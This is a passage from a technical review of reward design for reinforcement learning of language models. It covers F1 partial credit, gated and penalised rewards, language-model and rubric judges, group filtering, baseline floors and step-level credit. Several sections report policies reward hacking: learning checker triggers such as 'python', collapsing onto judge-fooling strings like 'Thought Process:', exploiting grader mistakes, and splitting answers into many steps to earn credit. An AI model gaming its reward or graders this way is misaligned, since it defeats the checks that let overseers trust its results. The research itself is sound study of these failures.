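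Training can tolerate some inverted groups because the correctly scored groups outweigh them. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if 20% of groups are inverted, the average update still points the right way, at 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60% of its normal strength. Errors in individual rollouts seem to do more damage. The best validation reward was 0.864 with 10% of rollouts inverted, compared with 0.891 with 10% of whole groups inverted.

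An F1 cutoff makes the same mistake every time it scores a given answer, and such consistent errors seem worse than random ones. When Plesner and colleagues had a language model predict test results instead of running the tests, the best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for clean tests. These were single runs.

Wrong gold answers are also consistent errors. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much when trained on incorrect answers as on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked that dataset and removed 16.4% of it because the supposedly incorrect answers were right. Training on the rest gave MATH-500 accuracy 9 points lower than training on correct answers, and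 no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box.

Lower rates of wrong labels did little damage. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's own most common wrong answer as the false label, and most models performed almost as well as with clean labels at rates up to 30%. Llama got worse at 50%, while Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science at up to 70%.

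A checker's error rate matters less when the policy can learn to trigger the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests checkers that always misjudge outputs with a certain property. Gupta and Joshi report that accepting any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model initially used the trigger, multiplied by the advantage the trigger brought. In Shang and colleagues' theory, the same product determines how quickly a partly right answer becomes more likely.

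Leaving the day out of every date and naming two candidates are both triggers of this kind, because a model can learn either habit once and use it on many questions. Confusing one date with another is not, because it helps on only one question. Since training can make these habits more common, a cutoff's error rate before training is a poor guide to the harm it will do.

### Paying secondary scores only for correct answers

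Many rewards include points for format, length or use of tools. A gate adds those points only if the answer is correct. If the correctness check is binary, every wrong answer then gets the lowest reward in its group, so none can have a positive advantage.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, used a gate to train a 30-billion-parameter agent that answers difficult Chinese medical questions by searching the web:

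| Answer | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | correct | 1.0 |
| Correct | incorrect | 0.8 |
| Wrong | either | 0 |

They compared this with a reward that added the format score whether or not the answer was right. Under the ungated reward, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. The agent had learned to give an answer before it ran out of space, even if the answer was wrong, because that earned the format points. With the gate, both scores rose. Lin and colleagues note that the format score was only a small part of the ungated reward. Its effect on training is consistent with the way GRPO enlarges small reward differences in groups where every answer is wrong.

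Wan and colleagues found no such harm. When they gave a small reward to rollouts that ended with a wrong answer instead of no answer, performance barely changed. The length of the task may explain the difference. Their agent could take at most ten turns, while questions in the *QuarkMedSearch* training data took about 27 tool calls on average, so stopping early on those questions would skip more of the necessary tool calls.

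With a gate, a group of all-wrong answers again gives no training signal. A gate also rules out small incentives to finish, such as the penalty for missing answers that stabilised F1 training in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* Lin and colleagues could still use one because they first trained the agent on worked examples and left out questions that were too hard. A gate stops wrong answers from benefiting from partial credit, but a correct answer can still get a negative advantage. If one of eight correct answers has a formatting mistake, its advantage is −2.65, the same as that of a lone wrong answer among seven right ones.

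Some search agents use F1 as the gate, which makes it a weaker check. *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.1 for searching if F1 is above zero, so one word shared with the gold answer is enough. It also adds 0.2 if the evidence the agent copied out contains the gold answer, even when the final answer is wrong. *SAAS* (2026) requires an F1 of 1 before the search term in its reward applies, but the F1 score itself has no gate.

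*SAAS* penalizes unnecessary searches, but its gate applies the penalty only to fully correct answers. A near miss on a three-word answer keeps its score of 0.67 however many searches it took, so it outscores a correct answer that has lost more than a third of a point. A designer can avoid this by gating bonuses but not penalties, or by keeping the total penalty smaller than the gap in score between a correct answer and the best near miss.

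Ungated points may be useful when they reward a step that the answer depends on. In Sinha, Frunza and colleagues' *Chart-RVR* (2025), 3-billion-parameter models learn to answer questions about charts. A correct answer earns 1 point, with a small tolerance for numbers. Whether or not the answer is right, a response can earn up to 7 more points, before weighting, for format, length, identifying the type of chart, reconstructing its data and following a reference line of reasoning. These models still beat models trained on worked examples, both on charts like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. Unlike placing a tag correctly, reading the data correctly helps a model answer the question. Sinha and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation only when it exceeds 1, so small differences in these points don't become large advantages.

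### Subtracting points from wrong answers

A penalty subtracts the same amount, d, from the reward of every wrong answer and leaves the rewards of correct answers unchanged. In the group that contains "14 March 1879", a penalty of d = 1 on the three wrong dates changes the rewards from 1, 0.67, 0.40 and 0 to 1, −0.33, −0.60 and −1. The advantage of "15 March 1879" falls from +0.41 to −0.13, so training now makes it less probable.

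When every answer in a group is wrong, the penalty lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and GRPO cancels this shift by subtracting the group's mean reward. The penalty therefore works only on questions that the model already answers correctly some of the time.

The penalty also has to be large when correct answers are rare. Take a group with n₁ correct answers, n₀ answers that share no words with the gold answer, and any number of near misses with an F1 of s. Adding d to every reward changes no advantage and makes the rewards 1 + d, 0 and s. A near miss is then above the mean exactly when:

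s > n₁(1 + d) / (n₁ + n₀)

Under GRPO, subtracting a penalty d from wrong answers has the same effect as dividing their partial credit by 1 + d, so a penalty of 1 halves it. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so adding d to every reward and then dividing by 1 + d doesn't change the advantages. The rewards become 1 for a correct answer, s/(1 + d) for a wrong answer with partial credit s, and 0 for a wrong answer with none. In a group with one correct answer, one near miss at 0.67 and six zeros, d must be at least 3.67 to keep the near miss from getting a positive advantage.

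The program must identify wrong answers before it can penalise them. If it uses exact match, it also penalises the correct answer "He was born on 14 March 1879". A more reliable check would solve that problem, but the designer could then use that check as the reward.

Penalties for other faults, such as bad formatting, can raise the advantage of wrong answers. *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives −1 for a badly formatted output and F1 for any other. If "1921" in the all-wrong group is badly formatted, the advantage of "1955", which is also wrong, rises from −0.94 to about −0.03.

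The format floor that Jayadas and colleagues tested has a smaller flaw of this kind. A well-formatted answer earns 0.1 if its F1 is zero and only its F1 otherwise, so an answer that shares words with the gold answer can earn less than one that shares none. If the gold answer is one word, a well-formatted 39-word answer that contains it earns 0.05, half the reward of a well-formatted answer that is completely wrong.

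### Extra rewards that cancel out

Reinforcement learning has a long-standing method for adding rewards without changing which behaviour is best. It assigns a number called a potential, Φ(s), to each state s. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written or retrieved so far. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight and is often 1 for language models. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) restates Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem that an extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy if and only if it has this form. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the potential lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

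Adding up the extra rewards over a whole rollout shows why they can't favour one outcome over another. With γ = 1:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate term cancels. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks of finite length the potential must be zero in every final state. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the prompt and is the same for every rollout in a group.

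Partial credit for a final answer is not potential-based. F1 equals exact match plus an extra reward for inexact answers. In the Einstein example, the extra reward is 0.67 for "15 March 1879" and 0 for "1955", whereas potential-based shaping would add the same total to both. Replacing exact match with F1 can therefore change which behaviour is best, as it does when naming two cities has a higher expected reward than naming the likelier one.

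Credit for progress, such as 0.2 when a search agent retrieves a passage containing the gold answer, could be potential-based if the program subtracted it at the end. *SIGHT* never subtracts its 0.2, so the theorem doesn't cover it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which rollouts training reinforces, and that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer rollouts.

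Subtracting partial credit later in the rollout makes it safe but removes most of its intended benefit. GRPO usually adds up a rollout's rewards and gives every token the same advantage, so credit that cancels out has no effect, and a group of all-wrong answers still provides no learning signal. Such credit can help only with algorithms that assign credit to individual steps, such as PPO, where it can show sooner which search was useful.

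### Using a language model as the judge

A language model can compare an answer with the gold answer by meaning, so it can accept "3/14/1879" and reject "15 March 1879". Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent on F1, then replaced F1 with the verdicts of an inexpensive judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They ran each version three times and report that the judge "substantially outperforms" F1. They show this in training curves but don't give a separate number for the gain. The agent's average score rose from 61.40 to 71.07, but that increase also reflects changes to the algorithm, the training data and the way the agent handles errors.

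Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from the same family as the training judge, graded the final results. Mistakes common to both models could have made the judge-trained agent look better than it was. Wan and colleagues checked 100 of the stronger model's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement, so shared mistakes probably explain little of the improvement.

Judging short answers against a reference seems easy for current models. The two Gemini models agreed on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues examined the 28 disagreements and found that the cheaper model was wrong in 15, but had accepted a wrong answer in only four of those. Using GPT-5 Nano, another inexpensive model, as the judge during training worked about as well.

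Judges are less reliable on harder material. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6%. J was therefore 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model. Replacing a good rule-based checker with a judge can make grading less accurate, which matters especially because false positives did more damage than false negatives in the experiment by Rad and colleagues.

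A policy can also find outputs that fool the judge. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The researchers searched the judge's own likely outputs for strings that fooled it, and retrained the judge to reject them. This reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42, but a new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges.

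Consulting a judge only when a rule-based check rejects an answer saves computation. Gupta and Joshi report that this added 2.6 to 2.8 points in mathematics and made each training step 6% longer. In question answering, the program could accept exact matches immediately and send everything else to the judge. This doesn't protect against answers that trick the judge, because every wrong answer still goes to it.

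### When the judge applies a rubric

Open-ended questions have no short gold answer, so designers often have a model check each answer against a list of criteria and add up the points. This is also partial credit, and the policy can exploit either the grader's mistakes or gaps in the list.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, checked the results.

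Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the credit the policy had just begun to receive on new criteria was rejected by all three panel members. The table shows this alongside the share of each grader's verdicts on the untrained model's responses that were wrong.

| Grader and subject | Wrongly accepted (%) | Wrongly rejected (%) | New credit rejected by the panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
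| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3 | 6.8 | 39, rising to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8 | 4.4 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8 | 3.2 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5 | 2.4 | 19–28, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader wrongly accepted about one criterion in ten, but by the end most of the new credit it gave was in error. Training favours whatever the grader accepts, so the grader's mistakes make up a growing share of what the policy learns. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

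Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 grading mistakes. The most common, at 32.9%, was accepting a response that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. The grader was supposed to accept a criterion only if the response met all of it. The policy therefore got full credit for a partial answer, which is more than F1 would usually give. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about one-seventh as often.

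A stronger grader did not make up for gaps in the rubric. After training with the strong grader on medical questions, the models on the judging panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

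The rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight went to things a response should contain and only 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. A response could earn most of the points by covering every topic in the rubric, even if some of its claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version once and call the link to the rubric's weighting a correlation, but a reward weighted this way would be expected to have that effect.

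A gate is a natural remedy, though they did not test one. Lin and colleagues used one to select worked examples for the medical search agent. Their rubric scored planning, tool use and use of evidence, but any factual error reduced the whole score to zero. As a training reward, this rule would prevent better coverage from offsetting a false claim, provided the grader could recognise the claim as false.

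## Filtering, baselines and schedules

Designers can also keep the same score and change how training uses it. They can discard some groups or rollouts, subtract a different baseline, or switch from partial credit to a binary reward partway through training.

### Removing whole groups

The best-known filter comes from *DAPO* (2025), which trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Its filter, dynamic sampling, keeps a group of G rollouts only if:

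0 < number of correct answers < G

Dynamic sampling discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Under a binary reward, these groups would have taken up places in the batch without changing the model. Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes that the researchers added to GRPO in turn, and it brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024.

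Bay and Yearick point out that with binary rewards, this rule keeps the same groups as a rule requiring the rewards' standard deviation to be above zero. With F1, the two rules differ. The four wrong dates from the Einstein example score 0.67, 0.40, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.28, so the second rule keeps the group and training reinforces "15 March 1879".

Several projects filter groups by the spread of their rewards. *Generative Reasoning Recommendation via LLMs* (2025) adopted this rule because its rewards are continuous and the original rule assumes scores of 0 or 1. Garg and colleagues also removed only groups with zero reward variance, so all-wrong groups with unequal scores stayed in their training data. *DSPO* (2025), which trains search agents on a binary reward, keeps a group if the sum of its rewards is between 0 and G. That formula is correct for binary rewards, but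 the F1 scores of the four wrong dates sum to 1.07, so that group would pass. If a developer copied the formula and then switched to F1, the filter would mostly stop working without raising an error.

Filtering on spread can also discard a group that contains a right answer. The group "3/14/1879", "1955", "1921" and "1931" would be discarded because all four answers have an F1 of 0, although the first is correct. *Where Groups Split* (2026) points out that with partial credit, zero variance no longer means that all the answers are right or all are wrong. A filter on spread is a reasonable choice for tasks with no clear pass or fail. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) uses one for parsing documents, but warns that some of the spread may come only from whether the output is valid JSON.

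For question answering, the filter should count correct answers with a separate check, such as exact match. This removes the group of four wrong dates. It also removes the group in which "3/14/1879" replaces "1921", because exact match wrongly marks "3/14/1879" as incorrect. That error happens to help, since F1 would have given the correct date an advantage of −0.94. A language model used as the filter would accept the date and keep the group, and the F1 update would then make the correct answer less likely.

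A correctness filter doesn't change the rewards for wrong answers in the groups it keeps. For example, if a group of 16 has one exact match, 14 zeros and one wrong answer with partial credit, that wrong answer still has a positive advantage if it scores above 1/15, or about 0.07.

### What filtering gives up

Many designers choose partial credit so that the model can learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. Filtering on correctness removes those groups. F1 can then only change how training ranks answers in groups that a binary reward could already learn from, so a designer who filters this way has little reason to use F1.

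Filtering also takes more computation. In the arithmetic training that Nie and colleagues logged, fewer than a third of groups were mixed, so filling a batch would require sampling more than three groups for each one kept. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering is most wasteful for small models, because most of their groups contain only wrong answers. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) adds that the filter shifts training towards prompts of middling difficulty. It proposes drawing more samples for hard prompts instead, which raises the chance of finding a right answer without rewarding wrong ones.

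Han and colleagues keep the all-wrong groups and give every answer to a prompt an advantage based on how the prompt's average reward compares with the batch average. Answers in a group of zeros therefore get a negative advantage. Their method relies on this comparison between prompts mainly when a group's answers agree. The four dates are all different, so under F1 the ordinary comparison within the group would dominate, and "15 March 1879" would probably still be reinforced.

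Other researchers want to reinforce the less serious failures. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) trains models to turn planning problems into optimisation code. A program that runs but gives the wrong number scores 0, an infeasible or unextractable one −0.1, and one with a basic syntax error −0.15. If a group of four wrong programs scores 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.15, the mean is −0.0625, so the two that score 0 get a positive advantage. Rollouts that hit a time or length limit don't count towards the mean. The paper reports that this combination improved success on single and repeated attempts. Partial credit is easier to justify here than for a wrong date that shares two words with the right one, because code that runs is closer to a solution than code that doesn't.

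In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They trained Qwen3-14B on simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent uses tools to update a shop's database. For each of five seeds, they collected one batch of rollouts and made one update from it with each reward. On a graded test measure, the untrained model averaged 0.522. The binary reward lowered this to 0.484, and a reward for partial progress on the database raised it to 0.563. Official task success was also 5.2 points higher with partial credit than with the binary reward.

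A version with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the advantage over the binary reward. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from having any gradient at all on groups where every rollout fails. A correctness filter would remove those groups. The experiment covers only one update, so it can't show whether partial credit would later keep the model stuck on partly correct outcomes.

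### Dropping only the wrong rollouts that gain

A narrower filter keeps the group but sets any positive advantage of a wrong rollout to zero. In the group of four wrong dates, this zeroes the advantages of "15 March 1879" and "March 1880" and leaves "1955" and "1921" at −0.94 each.

With the filter, "15 March 1879" and "March 1880" can still become more likely, though both are wrong. Lowering the probability of "1955" and "1921" frees probability for the other answers, and common answers gain the most. If the four dates are the simple softmax policy's only possible answers, each with a probability of 25%, ordinary GRPO raises the logit of "15 March 1879" by 1.41, and GRPO with the filter raises it by 0.47. The logit of "March 1880" also rises by 0.47, so training no longer favors the closer date. In a real model, some of the freed probability would go to answers outside the group, possibly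 including the right one.

The filter also leaves more negative than positive advantages. Wu and colleagues blame this imbalance for the collapse of their search agents, so anyone using the filter should watch for garbled output.

Recentring the remaining advantages restores the balance but can undo the filter. *GRPODropout* (2026), which drops rollouts based on their estimated effect on output diversity, subtracts a new baseline from the ones it keeps. If that baseline were the mean score of the remaining wrong dates, "1955" and "1921" would both have an advantage of zero and the group would have no effect. If the remaining wrong answers had different scores, the best of them would get a positive advantage, which the filter was meant to prevent.

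*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the penalty on a wrong rollout larger or smaller, but caps the change at a fixed fraction of the penalty's size to avoid changing its sign. With a cap of one-half, a penalty of −0.94 can shrink only to −0.47. The proof that wrong rollouts stay negative assumes that they start negative, which F1 doesn't guarantee. For all-wrong groups, the paper recommends dynamic sampling as well.

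### Putting a floor under the baseline

CoRPO, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, sets a minimum value for the baseline:

baseline = max(correctness threshold, group mean)

The threshold is the lowest reward that counts as correct. While the group's mean reward is below the threshold, the baseline stays at the threshold, so every incorrect answer gets a negative advantage. Once the mean passes the threshold, the mean becomes the baseline, as in GRPO, and a correct answer gets a positive advantage only if it scores above the mean.

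The result depends on the threshold. The table gives the advantages of the four wrong dates, without division by the standard deviation.

| Answer | F1 | Group mean (0.27) | Threshold of 0.6 | Threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 1879 | 0.67 | +0.40 | +0.07 | −0.33 |
| March 1880 | 0.40 | +0.13 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1955 or 1921 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

A threshold of 0.6 still reinforces "15 March 1879", though much less than before. A threshold of 1 gives every answer that scores below 1 a negative advantage, but it gives the exact answer "14 March 1879" an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so training never directly reinforces any answer. A threshold just below 1 doesn't help much. At 0.95, an exact answer gets only +0.05, even in a mostly wrong group.

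Garg and colleagues didn't have this difficulty, because their threshold of 0 lies in a gap between the rewards for failures and successes. A designer with a separate correctness check can create a similar gap under F1 by subtracting 1 from the score of every wrong answer and setting the threshold to 0. In a mostly wrong group, the exact date then gets +1 and "15 March 1879" gets −0.33. Ordinary GRPO cancels this penalty in an all-wrong group, but CoRPO's fixed baseline preserves it.

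#### What the guarantee covers

CoRPO ensures that each wrong rollout gets a negative advantage, but a wrong answer can still become more likely on average. If the group mean always stays below the threshold, the baseline is constant and doesn't change the average update, so "15 March 1879" tends to gain probability whenever it scores above the policy's average. Training lowers its probability each time the model samples it, but lowers the probabilities of "1955" and "1921" more when the model samples them. If the four equally likely dates are the only possible answers, one update from this group raises the logit of "15 March 1879" by 0.40 whether the baseline is the group mean or 1.

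The methods differ more in a single update when likely answers are missing from the group. A baseline of 1 lowers the probability of all four sampled dates and raises the probability of answers the model didn't sample, including the right one. The group-mean baseline moves probability towards the higher-scoring wrong dates. CoRPO may therefore make the policy slower to settle on answers it happened to sample early. Garg and colleagues explain their results similarly.

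#### Results against GRPO

Garg and colleagues trained their solution judges on either coding or mathematics and tested each judge on both. The scores are average accuracy over 16 attempts (mean@16).

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO (%) | CoRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

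CoRPO did worse than GRPO on the subject it trained on and negligibly better on the other one. It also progressed more slowly on hard problems at first. Halfway through training on coding, the CoRPO model judged 75.6% of hard coding items correctly at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, the figures were 80.9% and 81.7%, partly because GRPO had got worse. On hard mathematics items, the CoRPO model finished ahead, with 81.2% against GRPO's 78.8%.

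These differences are small and were measured on small validation sets, with 196 coding items and 157 mathematics items. The 1.5-point gain in mathematics amounts to between two and three items, and Garg and colleagues give no results from repeated runs. They tested one model on one kind of task, with a reward that already separated right from wrong. They found that 18% of rollouts in a batch were failures with positive advantages, so the problem exists, but their results don't show that fixing it makes a model more accurate.

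Garg and colleagues also tried a finer scale, on which the model rated solutions from 0 to 10 instead of choosing among four values. Under CoRPO, in-domain accuracy was 37% with the finer scale and 56% with the coarser one. They suggest that small amounts of partial credit made the training signal worse. The same may apply to F1, which also has many levels, but changing the scale also changed the rating task the model had to learn.

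Choosing a threshold for F1 would be hard in any case. Garg and colleagues advise placing it near both the score that separates right answers from wrong ones and the average reward on problems of medium difficulty. For F1, the first is close to 1, but the second may be closer to 0.4.

### Partial credit first, binary reward later

A schedule uses partial credit while the model almost never succeeds, and switches to a binary reward before the model converges on partly right answers. In Shang and colleagues' theory, the right answer must still be likely enough to be sampled after the switch, or the binary reward has nothing to reinforce.

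The best evidence comes from *RL Grokking Recipe*, which introduced DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems. One group uses an invented language based on *Manufactoria*, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the HAS family of problems, the program must accept every tape that contains a given pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

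The researchers trained the model with GRPO on 742 HAS problems in three ways:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary | No progress |
| Pass rate | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Pass rate, then binary | Under 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Training with the pass rate alone as the reward produced programs that passed some tests but almost none that passed all of them. It still brought the model to a point where a binary reward could work. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would produce about three correct programs every four steps. The model may therefore have learned something during the long flat period that the average score didn't show.

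The warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder family from the same game. The pass rate rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. The researchers also reached near-complete success on HAS without the partial-credit warm-up, by training first on easier families and then on REGEX, which also involves matching patterns. Training on a similarly difficult family about comparing numbers didn't help.

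HAS is an unusually good case for a schedule because one strategy solves every problem in the family, so a single success can help the model with the other 741. Factual questions often lack this overlap, since learning Einstein's date of birth doesn't help with anyone else's. On ordinary contest problems, some of which the model could already solve, the two-stage run in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* only matched the binary reward alone. A warm-up seems worth trying when success is close to zero and the problems share a method.

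*KnowCoder-A1* (2025) uses a different schedule for questions whose answers are sets of items from a database. It never switches to a binary reward. It starts with a score that gives more weight to precision, and later changes to F1. Both are cases of:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

F1 sets β to 1, and the early score sets it to 0.5. If the gold answer has two items and the model gives only one of them, the early score is 0.83 and F1 is 0.67. The model first learns to give correct items, and later gains more reward from finding the rest.

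The early score also discourages listing several candidates. For a question with one right answer, naming two candidates scores 0.56 if either is right, so adding the second raises the expected score only if it is more than 80% as likely to be right as the first. Under F1, the threshold is 50%. Switching to F1 later therefore increases the incentive to list several candidates, which a designer worried about wrong answers would want to reduce.

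### Keeping the good steps of failed rollouts

A filter discards an all-wrong group, and a threshold of 1 penalises every token in it. But a search agent may find the right page and misread it, and a proof may go wrong only in its last line. A single score treats every step of such a rollout alike, so a low score discourages the good steps and partial credit reinforces the mistake. The alternative is to give different parts of a rollout different advantages.

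#### Softer penalties for useful searches

Wu and colleagues do this for search agents trained on F1. For each question, they take the highest-scoring rollouts, provided that the score is at least 0.7, and collect the documents those rollouts retrieved. Each search in the other rollouts then gets a score c, the share of its documents that are in this collection. If the search has a negative advantage A, the program replaces it with:

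A × (1 − c)

If a search finds three documents and two of them are in the collection, its penalty is cut to a third. Repeated searches don't get this reduction, so the agent can't avoid penalties by issuing the same query again. DeepSeek-V3.2, used as a judge, rated 17% of searches as helpful when c was 0 and 83% when c was 1, so c is a rough but useful guide to whether a search helped.

The full method also moves the opening reasoning tag into the prompt, so that training no longer adjusts the tag's probability. To balance the negative advantages on final answers, it scales up the positive ones. The table shows the average F1 of Qwen2.5-7B over seven benchmarks as each part is added.

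| Version | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 49.15 |
| With the tag in the prompt | 52.63 |
| With softer penalties too | 56.25 |
| With balanced final answers too | 56.70 |

The average relative gain over GRPO across three models was 11.8%. Part of this gain comes from more stable training, because standard GRPO collapsed on all three models and its scores were taken from checkpoints before the collapse. Precise credit also matters less than it appears from the table, because halving every negative advantage on the search steps gave 55.1%, only 1.6 points below judging each search separately.

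This method reduces the penalties on good steps but doesn't stop training from reinforcing wrong answers. The wrong answer "15 March 1879" keeps its positive advantage, and the balancing step can increase it. If no answer in a group scores 0.7, the collection is empty and the searches keep their full penalties. The method therefore doesn't help when every answer in a group is a wrong three-word date, even if the agent found the right page.

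#### Credit up to the first error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, separate good steps from the wrong answer more completely. Of the 3,000 wrong rollouts they examined from training on mathematics, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. On eight of 30 contest problems, the model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from a correct opening. Some of those successes may be due to extra attempts, since 32 openings with 32 continuations each give up to 1,024 tries.

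One method uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, solely to locate the first error. Tokens in a correct solution get a value of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The method averages these values within each rollout, averages the results across the group, and subtracts that group average from each token's value.

Suppose all four rollouts in a group are wrong, have the same length and go wrong after the first third. Tokens before the error have a value of 0.5 and tokens after it have a value of 0, so each rollout averages 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17. The good openings get an advantage of 0.5 − 0.17 = +0.33, and everything from the first error on gets −0.17. The group therefore provides a training signal and still makes the wrong answers less likely, at least through the update to their own tokens. This holds for any group, because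 tokens after the error have a value of 0 and the mean can't be negative, but it depends on finding the error.

Liu and colleagues compared this with a binary reward and with two methods that turn step scores into partial credit for the whole solution. They averaged each method's results over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
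| Binary | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Average step score added to correctness | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Credit for the share of correct steps | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| Credit for the correct opening only | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Whole-solution credit did worse than the binary reward in five of six cases, while credit for the opening alone did better in all three. This is good evidence that the placement of credit matters, although the opening-only method also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Gains of 1.4 to 1.9 points are modest for a method that needs an extra model to check every step.

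The model also learned to exploit the method by splitting its work into many small steps. The program recognised steps by their labels ("Step 1", "Step 2"), so smaller steps earned the model credit for more text before the error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by giving no credit for the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the question. They acknowledge that the method still depends on the step labels.

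Some designs replace the process reward model with reference material. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) splits a hard problem into smaller ones with checkable answers and gives credit only for those solved before the first failure. If the model solves the first, second and fourth of four subproblems, it gets credit for two. Without this rule, it could get credit for a later answer that didn't follow from its own work.

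*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) compares a model's solution with points along a reference solution. A model that reaches a later point gets full credit for the earlier points it made unnecessary, so it loses no credit by taking a shortcut. With this rule, the same policies are best under partial credit and under the final-answer reward, which F1 does not guarantee.

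#### When step credit is too narrow

Step credit can also make training worse. In their customer-service experiment, Zhou and colleagues assigned the partial-progress reward only to the turns that moved the database closer to the right state, and the test score fell from 0.563 to 0.510. Giving the same concentrated credit to random turns produced 0.513, so identifying the turns that made progress brought no measurable benefit.

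The problem was that most of the five to eight tool calls in a successful rollout only looked up information. In 98% of rollouts, all the measurable progress came in a single turn, when the agent changed the database. The lookups got no credit, although the agent couldn't have made the change without them. In a simulation, concentrating credit only beat spreading it evenly when the checker could assess about 80% of the necessary steps. Liu and colleagues' method credits nearly the whole correct opening, and Wu and colleagues' method assesses every search, so both avoid this problem. It would recur if a search agent earned credit only for the query that retrieved the gold answer, because on a multi-hop question the earlier searches make that query possible.
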